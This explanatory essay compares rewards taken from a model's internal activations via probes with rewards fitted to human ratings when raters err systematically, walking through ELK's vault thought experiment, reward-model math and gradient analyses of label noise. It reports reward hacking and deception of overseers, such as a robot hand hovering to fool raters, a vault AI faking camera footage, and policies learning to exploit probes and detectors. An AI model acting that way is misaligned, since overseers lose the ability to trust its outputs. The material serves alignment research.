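# Rewards from a model's internal representations compared with human labels when raters are systematically wrong

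## The two training signals and three kinds of labelling error

A large language model first learns by predicting the next word in an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. It can then continue a document, but it does not reliably answer questions the way its developers want, so they train it further. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge the model's answers, and developers reward the model for producing more of the kind those people favoured. The obvious weakness of this method is that when people repeatedly make the same mistake, the training teaches the model to produce the answers they wrongly favoured.

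Some researchers therefore propose rewarding a model according to its internal states instead of its raters' verdicts. A model may contain information that its raters lack, and some of this latent knowledge can be recovered from its internal states whether or not its answers express it. Whether such a reward would help depends on what kind of mistake the raters made, who decided which internal state counts as "true", and what evidence they used.

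### From a comparison to a reward

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, set the pattern for learning rewards from human labels, though they used simulated robots and Atari games rather than language. They showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which clip was better, a choice that typically took three to five seconds. A neural network learned to predict these choices, and an agent then trained on the network's predictions, so people had to judge less than 1% of what the agent did.

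With language models, people compare two answers to the same prompt instead of two clips. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard recipe. Developers first train a model to follow instructions, then collect human comparisons and fit a reward model to them, and finally optimise the language model, called the policy, against the reward model's scores. A human label is any single judgment a person contributes to this process, such as that one answer is better than another or that an answer is true.

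The link between comparisons and scores is the Bradley-Terry formula. For a prompt $x$ and two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$, it gives the probability that a rater prefers the first:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. Adding ten points to every answer's score doesn't change these percentages, because they depend only on the gap between scores.

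Nobody observes $r$ directly, so developers fit it by minimising $-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$ over all the comparisons, where $y_c$ is the answer the rater chose and $y_r$ the one the rater rejected. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. The loss does not depend on whether $y_c$ was correct, so if raters pick a false answer, the fit raises its score. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a labeller may favour an answer for its length, or for its confidence even when it is wrong.

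The last step is ordinary reinforcement learning. The policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for changing too much from the starting model.

### From an activation to a reward

While a network processes a text, it computes a long list of numbers at every layer for every token (a word or piece of a word). These numbers are its activations. Write $h$ for the list at one chosen layer and token. A linear probe is a small classifier that turns the list into a probability:

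$$p = \sigma(w_1 h_1 + w_2 h_2 + \dots + w_d h_d + b)$$

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight $w$, adds the results and a constant $b$, and passes the sum through a sigmoid. The researcher fits only the weights and the constant, and leaves the network unchanged. Cundy and Gleave (2025) built a typical probe in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. It uses the activations at a middle layer, at the last token of an answer, to estimate whether the answer is deceptive.

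A probe closely resembles a standard reward model, which, as Lambert notes, is a language model with a small linear head that converts its final activations into a score. But reward-model training usually adjusts the whole network beneath the head as well, so that its activations help predict raters' labels. Training a probe leaves the network unchanged, so the probe can only use the activations that earlier training produced.

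That restriction is also the main argument for probes. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) point out in *Features as Rewards* that a very flexible reward model can fit a limited set of labels in many ways, some of which generalise badly. A probe has far fewer ways to fit them, and if the network already represents the relevant property, a few examples may be enough to find it. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a linear probe on a 1.7-billion-parameter model reached a macro-F1 (a classification score with a maximum of 1) of 0.767 after training on 50 science questions and 0.834 after 1,000. More elaborate readouts reached at most 0.840.

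To make an internal-representation reward, the developer runs the policy's answer through a model, computes $p$ (or the raw sum before the sigmoid), and uses the result in place of the reward model's score. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) uses a probe in this way to reward a generator of practice problems. It takes the activations from a frozen copy of the original model, so the policy can raise its reward only by writing different text, not by shifting its own activations. The paper also points out that a probe that classifies well can still be useless as a reward if it gives nearly the same score to everything the policy currently writes.

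### Whose labels does the probe depend on?

Most of these experiments trained the probe on labelled examples, so it is misleading to describe them as comparing "the model's own knowledge against human labels". Prasad and colleagues took their labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large commercial model, which checked claims with web search. Cundy and Gleave gave their probe the ground truth (the correct answer, known to the experimenter) for 5% of a dataset of about 65,000 examples, or roughly 3,000.

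EleutherAI, a research group that works on open language models, describes two methods that try to do without labels. Both start from pairs made of a statement and its negation. Contrast Consistent Search fits a probe whose probabilities for the two sum to one, with a further term that discourages it from giving 50% to both. The other method finds the direction along which the activations of statements and negations differ most. Neither uses labels for these steps, but the second method doesn't establish which end of the direction is "true" and which is "false". EleutherAI's researchers used labelled examples to decide, which takes much less labelling than a training set would.

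The comparison is often between many cheap labels used directly as the training target and a few clean labels used to select something the model already represents. Clean labels are those someone has checked carefully enough to treat as ground truth. Cundy and Gleave's setup has this difference: their simulated low-cost labellers prefer a lie when they fail to notice it, while their high-cost labellers prefer the truth. If the policy becomes more honest, some of the improvement may come from the clean labels rather than the activations. A fair test would also give the conventional reward model the same clean labels.

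Cundy and Gleave's reason for keeping the cheap labels is that low-cost labellers can still tell a better honest answer from a worse one, for instance by whether it solved the user's problem. Their dataset has no measure of answer quality, so they could not test how much this helps.

### A slip, a fabrication and a myth

Suppose a company pays raters to compare pairs of answers and allows them three minutes a pair. Three of the labels come back wrong.

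An idiosyncratic error is a mistake peculiar to one rater or one occasion and independent of what other raters get wrong, as when a tired rater prefers the answer that February has 28 days in a leap year over the answer that it has 29. Such errors are easy to average out. If each rater has a 10% chance of slipping, a majority vote of five is wrong less than 1% of the time. A reward model can get a similar benefit without repeat votes, because it is fitted to thousands of comparisons and the slips have no pattern for it to learn. Christiano and colleagues included these errors in their formula by assuming that raters choose at random 10% of the time, so the predicted preference never goes above 95%, however large the gap in scores. A probe averages out slips in its own training labels in much the same way. It might also help by flagging individual labels that look wrong, so that someone can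 check them again.

Fatigue does not always produce this kind of error, though. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) argue that if stressful working conditions push raters' judgments in one direction for long enough, the effect survives averaging, even when the raters' states are independent of one another. This is a hypothesis; they plan an audit but have not measured an effect. Their logic is still sound, because whether errors survive averaging depends on whether they point in the same direction, and knowing that a rater was tired is not enough to tell.

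The next question was whether a certain supplement improves memory. One answer cited a nonexistent trial with 412 participants, named the journal and gave the percentage improvement. The other answer admitted that the evidence was thin. Checking the citation would have taken half an hour, so nearly every rater chose the answer that cited the trial. This is a rater-pool error, meaning one that raters share because of how they work but that the training text as a whole does not repeat. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists this mechanism, in which annotators short of time fall back on rules of thumb and superficial features, among its common failure modes.

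Extra votes make this worse. If eight raters in ten would accept the invented trial, a majority of five accepts it 94% of the time, and a larger panel accepts it even more often. The raters also mostly agree, so a quality check based on agreement will pass the label. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) makes the general point that labelling error can distort results even when agreement between raters is high. A reward model trained on such labels learns to score precise citations highly, and the policy learns to supply them.

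The company could fix this with human labels by giving raters half an hour and a search engine, but it would then be paying for clean labels. A reward based on internal representations could help here. The invented trial appears nowhere in the training text, so the network had no reason there to represent it as fact, and the activations may well differ between citations the model has recalled and ones it has made up. A probe fitted to a few hundred carefully checked citations could detect that difference in the rest. It is much less clear what the same probe would learn from the hurried raters' verdicts. It might track what the model represents as true (a "direct translator") or what a human would conclude (a "human simulator"), a distinction central to the arguments about latent knowledge.

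Finally, a user asked whether shaving makes hair grow back thicker. It doesn't, but the raters believed that it does, and so do the writers of many web pages. This is a shared error, a false belief held by the raters and repeated in the text the model learned from. Giving raters more time won't help if they see no reason to look anything up. The activations may not contain a more accurate answer either, because the model learned about hair from the same culture as the raters.

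The error can sometimes be corrected. Dermatologists have written about shaving too, and a network trained on both popular and medical writing might represent what people commonly say separately from what medical sources support. Clean labels could then select the medical view, but only if they include cases where popular belief is wrong. If the public is right about every checked example, "true" and "widely believed" fit the labels equally well. The checker also has to look up the answer, since they may believe the myth themselves. If the training text contained neither a correction nor the evidence to work one out, no probe could find the truth.

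Rater-pool errors and shared errors are both systematic, meaning they follow a pattern that a learner could predict. Someone who sees only the labels cannot tell them apart, because raters confidently agree on a wrong answer in both the invented trial and the shaving myth. The training text contains different information in the two cases, so an internal signal might correct one kind of error and repeat the other.

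### How to score a detector

Claims about probes usually come with a figure called AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For example, a probe for fabricated citations might score four fabricated answers 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five genuine ones 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. The fabricated answer scores higher in 17 of the 20 possible pairs of a fabricated and a genuine answer, so the AUROC is 0.85.

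To act on the scores, someone must choose a threshold. Flagging everything above 0.5 catches three of the four fabrications (a true positive rate of 75%) and wrongly flags one of the five genuine answers (a false positive rate of 20%). Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes the false alarm but catches only half the fabrications. The AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, because it describes the ranking.

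When fabrications are rare, a 20% false positive rate produces far more false alarms than correct detections. Among 1,000 answers with 20 fabrications, this detector would catch 15 and wrongly flag 196. Cundy and Gleave's lie detector did far better, catching about 91% of deceptive answers at a 1% false positive rate. On the same 1,000 answers, that would mean 18 catches and 10 false alarms. At a 0.1% false positive rate, it caught about 68% of deceptive answers.

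A probe with a high AUROC can also miss many of the cases it is meant to detect. One of Prasad and colleagues' probes for hallucinated claims had an AUROC of 0.94 on held-out data. They also ran it as part of a complete monitoring system on the trained policy's output, with a fixed threshold of 0.7. There, about 85% of its flags were correct, but it caught only 56% of the hallucinations.

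## The arguments for and against trusting latent knowledge over ratings

The case for using a model's latent knowledge starts with the errors in human ratings. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) discusses these errors in item 20 of *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. He argues that they are regular, predictable and short to describe, so whatever best predicts the ratings must also predict the errors. A system that searches for the highest predicted rating will then tend to find cases that raters get wrong.

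For example, a reward model more accurately predicts the choices of the hurried raters who preferred the invented trial if it learns both what makes an answer correct and that these raters like precise citations.

Yudkowsky goes much further and concludes that perfectly maximising such a reward would kill the people who assign it. Eli Tyre could not see why a slightly wrong reward model would be catastrophic. He expected it only to lose some value in the places where it was wrong, and in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (2023) he put this question to John Wentworth, who works on making AI systems pursue what people intend.

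Wentworth replied that ratings are roughly right about familiar cases but wildly wrong about some others, and that a strong search for high ratings will find those errors. He said that an approximation that was only slightly off everywhere would do no harm. Tyre offered a counterexample from an ordinary situation. When he was 20, he tried to maximise the number of pages he read per day and drifted towards lighter books. But his example also fits Wentworth's account fairly well, because pages per day stopped being a reasonable measure once Tyre chose books to raise the count.

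Wentworth also conceded that item 20 describes what happens if a system pursues ratings, but doesn't show that a system trained on ratings will pursue them. A model trained on a huge number of examples of people labelled "happy" or "unhappy" might learn what happiness is, or it might learn what gets the label "happy".

Burns, Ye and colleagues make a milder version of the complaint in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They argue that a model trained to please raters may make errors the raters can't detect, so they look for latent knowledge directly in the model's activations.

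### The vault and its two reporters

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain why a model's latent knowledge might be hard to find. They imagine an AI system in charge of a vault that holds a diamond and is full of sensors, locks and motors. One part of the system, the predictor, takes the start of a camera recording and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the rest of the recording. A search procedure tests many sequences with the predictor and carries out the one whose predicted recording people would rate best.

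Some of these plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people judge them by the recording alone. The search may then find a plan that loses the diamond but feeds the camera a false picture, and people give it a top rating because the recording looks perfect. Something similar has happened on a small scale. A simulated robot hand, trained on people's judgments of video clips, learned to hover between the camera and a ball so that it appeared to be grasping the ball.

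But the predictor got the recording right, so its computation had to account for the camera no longer showing the room. Christiano and colleagues try to extract this information by adding a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People supply the training answers, but only for recordings they fully understand. These might show a weaker AI running the vault, whose attempts at tampering are obvious.

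The report makes the problem precise by supposing that the predictor uses a Bayes net, a set of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. The predictor's net might have a variable for what is at every point in space. The person who labels the recordings has a different Bayes net, with a single variable for the diamond's location that takes values such as "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack".

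A *direct translator* finds the diamond in the predictor's variables and gives the matching value of the person's variable. A *human simulator* computes what a person would conclude from only the predicted recording and the actions, and gives that conclusion as its answer.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Rater: is the diamond there? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
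| A quiet night | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A clumsy theft | An empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A thief tapes a photograph over the lens | A hand, then a still picture | No | No | No |
| An incomprehensible plan swaps in a perfect fake | The diamond | Yes (wrong) | No | Yes |

Only the perfect fake separates the two reporters, and it is the one case that raters can't label correctly.

Training compares a reporter's answers only with the labels. If people label 1,000 recordings without a mistake, the direct translator and the human simulator both match all 1,000 labels and have the same loss. If people get ten wrong because the recordings misled them, the direct translator matches 990 labels, while the human simulator still matches all 1,000.

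Only systematic errors favour the simulator, so Christiano and colleagues slightly overstate the point when they say that any human mistake does. If the ten mistakes were slips of the finger, unrelated to anything in the recordings, the simulator couldn't predict them and would match about 990 labels, the same as the other reporter.

None of this shows that training will produce a human simulator. The report calls it plausible that a reporter would learn to translate, since the predictor has already worked out what is going on. But the report applies a worst-case standard, in which a "builder" proposes a training method, a "breaker" describes a situation where it fails, and the method is rejected even if that situation is unlikely. The counterexamples therefore show that a method isn't guaranteed to work, but not how often it would fail on a real network.

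### The hopeful argument

The case for rewarding a model according to its latent knowledge needs four premises:

1. Where raters go wrong, the model has a better estimate of the truth than they do.
2. The model represents this estimate in a form that a probe or similar readout can recover.
3. A few clean labels, or some structural property of truth, can pick the estimate out from everything else the model represents.
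4. The readout stays right on the cases where raters would be wrong.

If each premise has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that they are all true is about 41%. But some premises are more doubtful than others, and how doubtful each one is depends on the kind of error raters make.

### Does the model have a better estimate?

A readout of a model's internal representations can beat raters on the questions they got wrong without being more accurate overall. On yes-or-no questions that raters answered wrongly, even a coin flip would be right about half the time. Following the readout reduces errors only if it corrects more mistakes than it introduces. Suppose raters get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, and a readout corrects 30 of those but errs on 60 that the raters had right. Following the readout would then produce 130 errors instead of 100.

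The vault example gives the predictor an advantage over raters because each new recording tests its predictions. Yudkowsky argues more generally that a false belief leads to false predictions, and that training then corrects whatever produced them. He doubts that training can give a system the right goals, but he expects it to produce accurate beliefs.

However, a language model mostly learns to predict text, and its only evidence about the world is what people have written. If a web page claims that shaving makes hair grow back thicker, the model predicts that page better by expecting the myth.

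Training text includes medical papers, measurements and news reports of events that hardly anyone foresaw, and a model that tracked only popular opinion would predict these badly. This is a convincing reason to trust latent knowledge over ratings for rater-pool errors, where a rater has three minutes and the model has already processed what the rater had no time to look up. It is much weaker for shared errors that the text itself repeats, such as the myth that shaving makes hair grow back thicker.

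### Can anyone read it?

A system can contain information that nobody knows how to find. *Alignment By Default* (Wentworth, 2020) gives the example of a simulation that follows every molecule in a forest. The simulation contains all the facts about the trees, but finding the part of it that corresponds to "tree" would take a lot of further work.

In many neural networks, a single neuron or a direction in the activations of a few neurons responds to trees. Wentworth's explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary that keeps the information relevant to things far away and drops the rest. For example, the exact position of a molecule in a trunk makes no predictable difference a mile away. A network can't pass every such detail from layer to layer, so it should learn summaries like this, many of which should match human concepts.

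John Wentworth gave a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would end up with a simple representation of human values, which are far messier than a concept like "tree". He has since said he is more confident about the things people value than about values themselves. Whether a diamond is in a room ought to be easier to represent than either.

Using a model's latent knowledge as a reward depends on the model representing the thing being rewarded. Christiano and colleagues describe a case where it might not, which they call an ontology mismatch. In their example, a model predicts camera recordings of a vault that holds a diamond. The best predictor might drop familiar concepts and have no variable for the diamond, even though it predicts every recording perfectly. Wentworth's view is that good predictors converge on the summaries humans use, rather than finding better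 ones of their own. Language models are a favourable case for this view, because a system that predicts human writing has to handle the concepts people write with.

A more practical worry is that a network might be able to compute whether a sentence is true if asked, but not have done so by the time the probe reads its activations. In that case, the activations contain no answer for the probe to find.

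There is some reason to expect a network to keep track of whether answers are correct, because doing so helps it predict text. After a run of correct answers, for example, the next answer will probably be correct too. Researchers can also write prompts that make correctness matter more for prediction. But keeping track of what a writer *believes* helps prediction in the same way, and often more directly.

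### Truth or popular belief?

A language model needs a detailed model of human opinion to predict text that people wrote, though a vault predictor might not need one. The language model's activations may therefore represent whether most people would call a statement true, alongside or instead of whether it is true. Even a simple linear probe could pick up people's opinion instead of the truth, because it can use a human simulator the model has already learned and doesn't have to construct one.

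Nor do the obvious logical properties of truth tell the two apart. Contrast Consistent Search, the label-free method that looks for consistent probabilities on a statement and its negation, minimises a loss that EleutherAI writes in this form:

$$L = \big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

Here $p^+$ is the probability the probe gives to the statement and $p^-$ the probability it gives to the negation. For the statement that shaving thickens hair, a probe that tracks the truth might give 0.05 to the statement and 0.95 to its negation, for a loss of 0.0025. A probe that tracks popular belief might give 0.95 and 0.05, for the same loss. The method would penalise a probe that gave 0.5 to both (a loss of 0.25), but it can't distinguish the first two probes, because people who believe the myth also consistently reject its negation.

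Supporters of label-free methods argue that questions far beyond human knowledge can distinguish a readout of the model's own estimate from a readout of popular belief. On those questions, the readout of the model's estimate should often be confident, while the readout of popular belief should hover around 50%. This might work for questions people know they can't answer, but it doesn't help with myths, such as the belief that shaving makes hair grow back thicker, because a readout of popular belief would be confident about those too.

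The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss rewarding reporters whose answers vary more when the predictor's internal state changes. A human simulator ignores most of that state, so its answers should vary less. The paper then gives a counterexample in which a recording doesn't show whether a guard left by the north door or the south door. A reporter could use the predictor's state as a source of random digits to choose a door. Its answers could then vary by any amount without being any more truthful.

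Experiments so far haven't found a structural property that clearly solves the problem. EleutherAI trained probes with added terms for consistency under negation and stability across paraphrases, and tested them on models fine-tuned to make errors when given a cue. Averaged over all layers, the best combinations reached an AUROC of 0.648 on hard questions in contexts where the model answered untruthfully. Taking the difference between the average activations for statements labelled true and those labelled false reached 0.63. The paraphrase term might have helped slightly, but the negation term made the results worse.

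In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues found that their label-free method for drawing skills out of pretrained models was competitive with training on human labels at three tasks: questions about common misconceptions, checking maths solutions and judging helpfulness. A chat assistant that they trained without human supervision also outperformed a similar human-supervised one. So human labels aren't always necessary. But these results compare performance across whole tasks, and a method can match human labels on average without doing better on the particular questions that people get wrong.

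Wentworth's 2020 essay describes how even poor labels could be enough. If the network already has a simple representation of what people want, a learner can score well by using it. The labels have to be good enough to identify that representation but too noisy for the learner to work out how the labelling process behaves. Wentworth warned that no labels may meet both conditions. He gave this route a 10–20% chance of working if the simple representation exists, and about 10% overall in the short term.

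Item 20 is in effect an argument that the window is closed. If raters' errors are regular and short to describe, the labelling process is easy to learn, and a stronger model with more data will learn it sooner. By the time of his conversation with Tyre, Wentworth himself expected that a system trained hard on ratings would end up pursuing its concept of the rating process, because pursuing the ratings would have brought more reward whenever they differed from what they stood for during training.

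Clean labels reverse that incentive because they reward the right answer on questions that most raters get wrong. As with the shaving myth, this works only if the clean labels cover such questions.

### Do the raters come back?

If people have to choose the readout from a model's internal representations, the problem of raters' systematic errors seems to return. One plan for advanced systems is to extract a concept such as "this sentence is true" from a pretrained model, build a reward model from it, and train the policy on that reward. If the extraction succeeds, the reward no longer contains the raters' systematic errors. But a rater still has to show the reward model what counts as true.

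The obvious argument for taking rewards from a model's internal representations is that this requires far fewer human labels. People who judge ten million answers under time pressure will make systematic errors. With only ten thousand answers, several people can check each one slowly, and a good readout of the model's representations could then extend their judgments to the other ten million.

Researchers who favour the plan accept that the rater problem applies to its first step, but reply that the problem combines two difficulties. The first is learning from labels that are sometimes wrong, more often on hard questions, when nobody knows which ones are wrong. The second is learning to answer hard questions from correct labels that cover only easy ones. Careful checking can turn the first difficulty into the second, which they think will take most of the work. The second difficulty is also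 the vault problem, since even perfect labels on easy recordings fit both reporters.

This reply is good for rater-pool errors, such as the invented trial, because careful checking largely produces correct labels for them. Careful checking may not correct shared errors, because the checkers may believe the myth too. If they mislabel 1% of the 10,000 answers for this reason, 100 labels will be wrong in the same direction, and adding checkers who share the belief won't catch any of them. The rater problem therefore returns at the readout in a smaller form, and it is worst for false beliefs that seem too obvious to check.

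### Cases that nobody labelled

Suppose the clean labels are correct, even on some cases that ordinary raters would get wrong. Christiano and colleagues explore how far such labels can help by imagining a human operator who runs the vault, tries to fool other people, and then labels the recordings truthfully. The camera's software might have a hundred flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits one of them, while an observer checks three others and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates the observer now gives wrong answers, and training penalizes it.

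But training doesn't penalize a reporter that simulates a *better* observer, one who patiently checks all hundred flaws. That reporter matches the operator's labels but still misses an attack based on physics that no human understands. The report then proposes having AI assistants teach people the missing physics. However, training a network to predict something, such as how proteins fold, may be much easier than training one to explain it. People's understanding could then lag indefinitely behind what the network can predict. Each improvement in the labels corrects more cases but still leaves some that the labellers can't understand.

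This objection is serious for systems far more capable than people, but it has much less force against present uses. A company that wants to stop rewarding invented citations only needs a readout that works on next month's citations, which will resemble the ones it checked this month. A modest set of clean labels can cover the mistakes that hurried raters usually make.

Using the readout as a reward creates a separate problem, because training changes the answers it has to judge. Tyre suggested collecting human ratings on a fixed set of descriptions, none of which would have been selected for fooling a rater. He then realized that a policy trained on the resulting reward model will learn to exploit that model instead of the raters. A policy trained on a probe will likewise learn to exploit the probe. Yudkowsky says in item 27 that training against a detector of bad thoughts produces partly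 better thoughts and partly bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

Choosing the answer with the highest probe score can make a rare error common, even though the probe's error rate stays the same. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is false but scores higher on the probe than any true answer. Someone who picks one answer at random gets one of these false answers 0.1% of the time. Someone who generates 1,000 answers and keeps the highest-scoring one does so 63% of the time.

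Developers can respond by limiting how far the policy moves from its starting point. This makes the policy less likely to exploit the probe's flaws, but it also reduces the improvement that training was meant to bring. They can instead use the probe's readout only as a check, which keeps it independent of training but means it can't serve as the reward.

### Which premises can be tested?

Researchers can test whether a model has a better estimate than the raters wherever the raters were wrong and the correct answer is known. They need to count the new mistakes the model's estimates introduce as well as the rater mistakes they correct. They also need to report errors particular to the rater pool separately from shared errors such as myths, since an average over both could hide a complete failure on myths.

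A probe that gets the right answer on questions where the model's own output is wrong shows that the information is present in the model and can be read out. A probe's failure hardly settles whether the information can be read, because the probe may have used the wrong layer or too simple a formula, or the network may never have computed the information.

To test whether clean labels or a structural property select truth over popular belief, an experimenter needs questions on which popular belief is wrong and must keep some of those questions out of the selection process.

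The hardest premise to test is that the readout stays accurate where raters would be wrong. Experimenters can withhold answers they know from less knowledgeable supervisors and check whether the readout is more accurate than the supervisors are. They can also train a policy with the readout as its reward and check the results independently. Both tests require an experimenter who knows the answers, so for questions that no person can answer, experimenters have to extrapolate from questions that people can answer.

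## The mathematics of which label errors a learner copies

Suppose five raters judge whether a statement is true, and each is wrong 30% of the time, independently of the others. A majority vote is wrong when at least three of them are, which has probability

$$\binom{5}{3}(0.3)^3(0.7)^2+\binom{5}{4}(0.3)^4(0.7)+(0.3)^5\approx 0.163$$

or about 16%. With twenty-five raters, it falls below 2%.

If all the raters share a misconception on 10% of the statements, and their errors on the other 90% are independent as before, five raters get about 25% of the statements wrong and twenty-five get about 12% wrong. Even a million raters get 10% wrong, because adding raters doesn't correct an error they all share.

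Many errors lie between these extremes. If $n$ raters give numerical scores, and their errors have variance $s^2$ and pairwise correlation $\rho$, the average of their scores has an error variance of

$$\frac{s^2}{n}\big(1+(n-1)\rho\big)$$

If raters' errors are uncorrelated, the variance of their average error shrinks towards zero as raters are added, but if the errors have a positive correlation $\rho$, it levels off at $\rho s^2$, where $s^2$ is the variance of a single rater's error. At a correlation of 0.2, twenty-five raters do little better than four independent ones, and an unlimited number would only match five.

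### Wrong labels that cancel in training

In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), Wilson, Huang and Huang worked out when errors average out across many questions, without repeat votes. They trained language models on maths problems with two different rewards. The ground-truth reward gives 1 to an answer that matches the reference solution and 0 to any other. For the majority-vote reward, the model answers each problem 16 times, and every answer that matches the most common one earns 1. These votes come from the model rather than people, but the same algebra applies to any reward that is sometimes wrong.

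For each problem, the training algorithm computes a gradient, a list of numbers that gives the direction in which to change the model's parameters. It adds up the gradients from a batch of problems and makes one update. When the majority answer is correct, both rewards produce the same gradient, so the two updates differ only because of problems where the majority is wrong. Wilson and colleagues write the majority-vote update as

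$$G_{\text{vote}}=(1-\beta)\,G_{\text{true}}+E_\perp$$

Here $G_{\text{true}}$ is the update from the ground-truth reward. The number $\beta$ measures how much the step shrinks, which acts roughly like a lower learning rate. The vector $E_\perp$ is perpendicular to the correct update, so it pushes training in a different direction.

The size of $E_\perp$ depends on how the errors add up. If $B$ vectors have typical length $s$ and average alignment $\rho$, their sum has squared length $Bs^2(1+(B-1)\rho)$, which has the same form as the formula for averaging raters. The sum of unrelated vectors grows only as $\sqrt{B}$, while the sum of vectors with a common direction eventually grows as $B$. Dividing the error by the correct update gives

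$$R^2=\varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}$$

where $R$ is the length of $E_\perp$ relative to the correct update and $\varepsilon$ is the share of problems with a wrong label. The errors have typical length $s_e$ and alignment $\rho_e$, and the correct gradients have $s_g$ and $\rho_g$.

For example, suppose 20% of the labels are wrong, the errors are as long as the correct gradients, and $\rho_g$ is 0.02. If the errors are unrelated, $R$ is 0.18 for a batch of 256 and 0.03 for a batch of 10,000. If the errors are as aligned with one another as the correct gradients are, $R$ is 0.26 for the smaller batch and 0.20 for the larger one, which is the lower limit for any batch size. In general, this limit is $\varepsilon (s_e/s_g)\sqrt{\rho_e/\rho_g}$.

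Random flips are the simplest case. If each reward $r$ of 0 or 1 has an independent chance $\varepsilon$ of flipping, its expected value is

$$(1-\varepsilon)r+\varepsilon(1-r)=\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)r$$

The algorithm subtracts each problem's average reward, which removes the constant $\varepsilon$. The expected update is therefore the correct one multiplied by $1-2\varepsilon$. With 30% of the rewards flipped, the expected update has the correct direction but only 40% of the correct length.

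Wilson and colleagues checked this on 636 problems with a 1.7-billion-parameter model. They flipped the same share of ground-truth rewards either at random or by a rule that marked the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest incorrect answers right. They then measured the cosine between each update and the correct one, correcting for noise from which problems were sampled. A cosine of 1 means the updates have the same direction, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative value means that training moves away from the correct update.

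| Share of rewards flipped | Cosine, random flips | Cosine, flips by the length rule |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 31% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Values above 1 come from sampling error in the correction, and the random result at 31% was too noisy for a confidence interval. With the length rule, the last update pointed away from the correct one even though about 69% of the rewards were right.

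Errors from a rater pool resemble those from the length rule. Hurried raters who prefer precise citations make the same kind of mistake on many questions, and the mistakes add up. But a shared preference doesn't have to do this much damage. An off-the-shelf reward model, which also favours certain kinds of answers, produced a cosine of 0.982 on the same problems, slightly but measurably below 1.

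The majority-vote errors behaved like random flips. On all five models that Wilson and colleagues measured, the cosine was within 0.02 of 1, and every confidence interval included 1. In the first training batch of a 4-billion-parameter model, 76 problems had a wrong majority answer. Wilson and colleagues estimated that the update still raised the expected ground-truth reward on 82% of those problems, because the rest of the batch influenced each problem far more than its own wrong label did.

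Errors that cancel within one update can still affect a whole training run. After 20 steps, the 4-billion-parameter model's majority-answer accuracy on a standard set of 500 maths problems had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with the majority-vote reward and to 84.5% with the ground-truth reward. In a shorter comparison on the hardest problems, doubling the batch didn't clearly close the gap. The errors from successive updates also pointed slightly in the same direction, so they built up faster than random errors would.

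Wilson and colleagues expect cancellation to fail for widely held misconceptions, but did not test any. It could fail even for myths about unrelated facts, such as shaving and lightning, because many people believe both. If a model represents what people believe, relying more on that representation earns a higher reward on both questions, so the two errors push training in the same direction. A model with no such representation would have to learn each myth separately. Whether label errors have a common direction therefore depends partly on what the learner can represent.

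### Only the representable part of an error gets through

Li and Cai make this dependence exact in *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026). They call the learner the student and the source of its labels the supervisor. Let $f$ be the function that gives the correct score for every question. The supervisor's labels follow $g=f+e$, where $e$ is its error. The student can produce only functions in a set $S$, such as the weighted sums of a fixed list of features.

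With unlimited data and squared loss (the average squared difference between the student's output and the label), training finds the function in $S$ that is closest to $g$. To see what the student learns, split both the truth and the error into a part inside $S$ and a part at right angles to it:

$$f=f_S+f_\perp,\qquad e=e_S+e_\perp$$

The closest function to $g$ in $S$ is $f_S+e_S$. Subtracting the truth leaves the student's own error, $e_S-f_\perp$. These two pieces are at right angles, so by Pythagoras's theorem their squared lengths add:

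$$\text{student risk}=\lVert f_\perp\rVert^2+\lVert e_S\rVert^2,\qquad \text{supervisor risk}=\lVert e_\perp\rVert^2+\lVert e_S\rVert^2$$

Risk here means average squared error. The term $\lVert f_\perp\rVert^2$ is unavoidable because the student would have this much error even with perfect labels. The student also copies exactly the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent. It has lower risk than its supervisor exactly when the error it doesn't copy, $\lVert e_\perp\rVert^2$, is larger than the unavoidable term.

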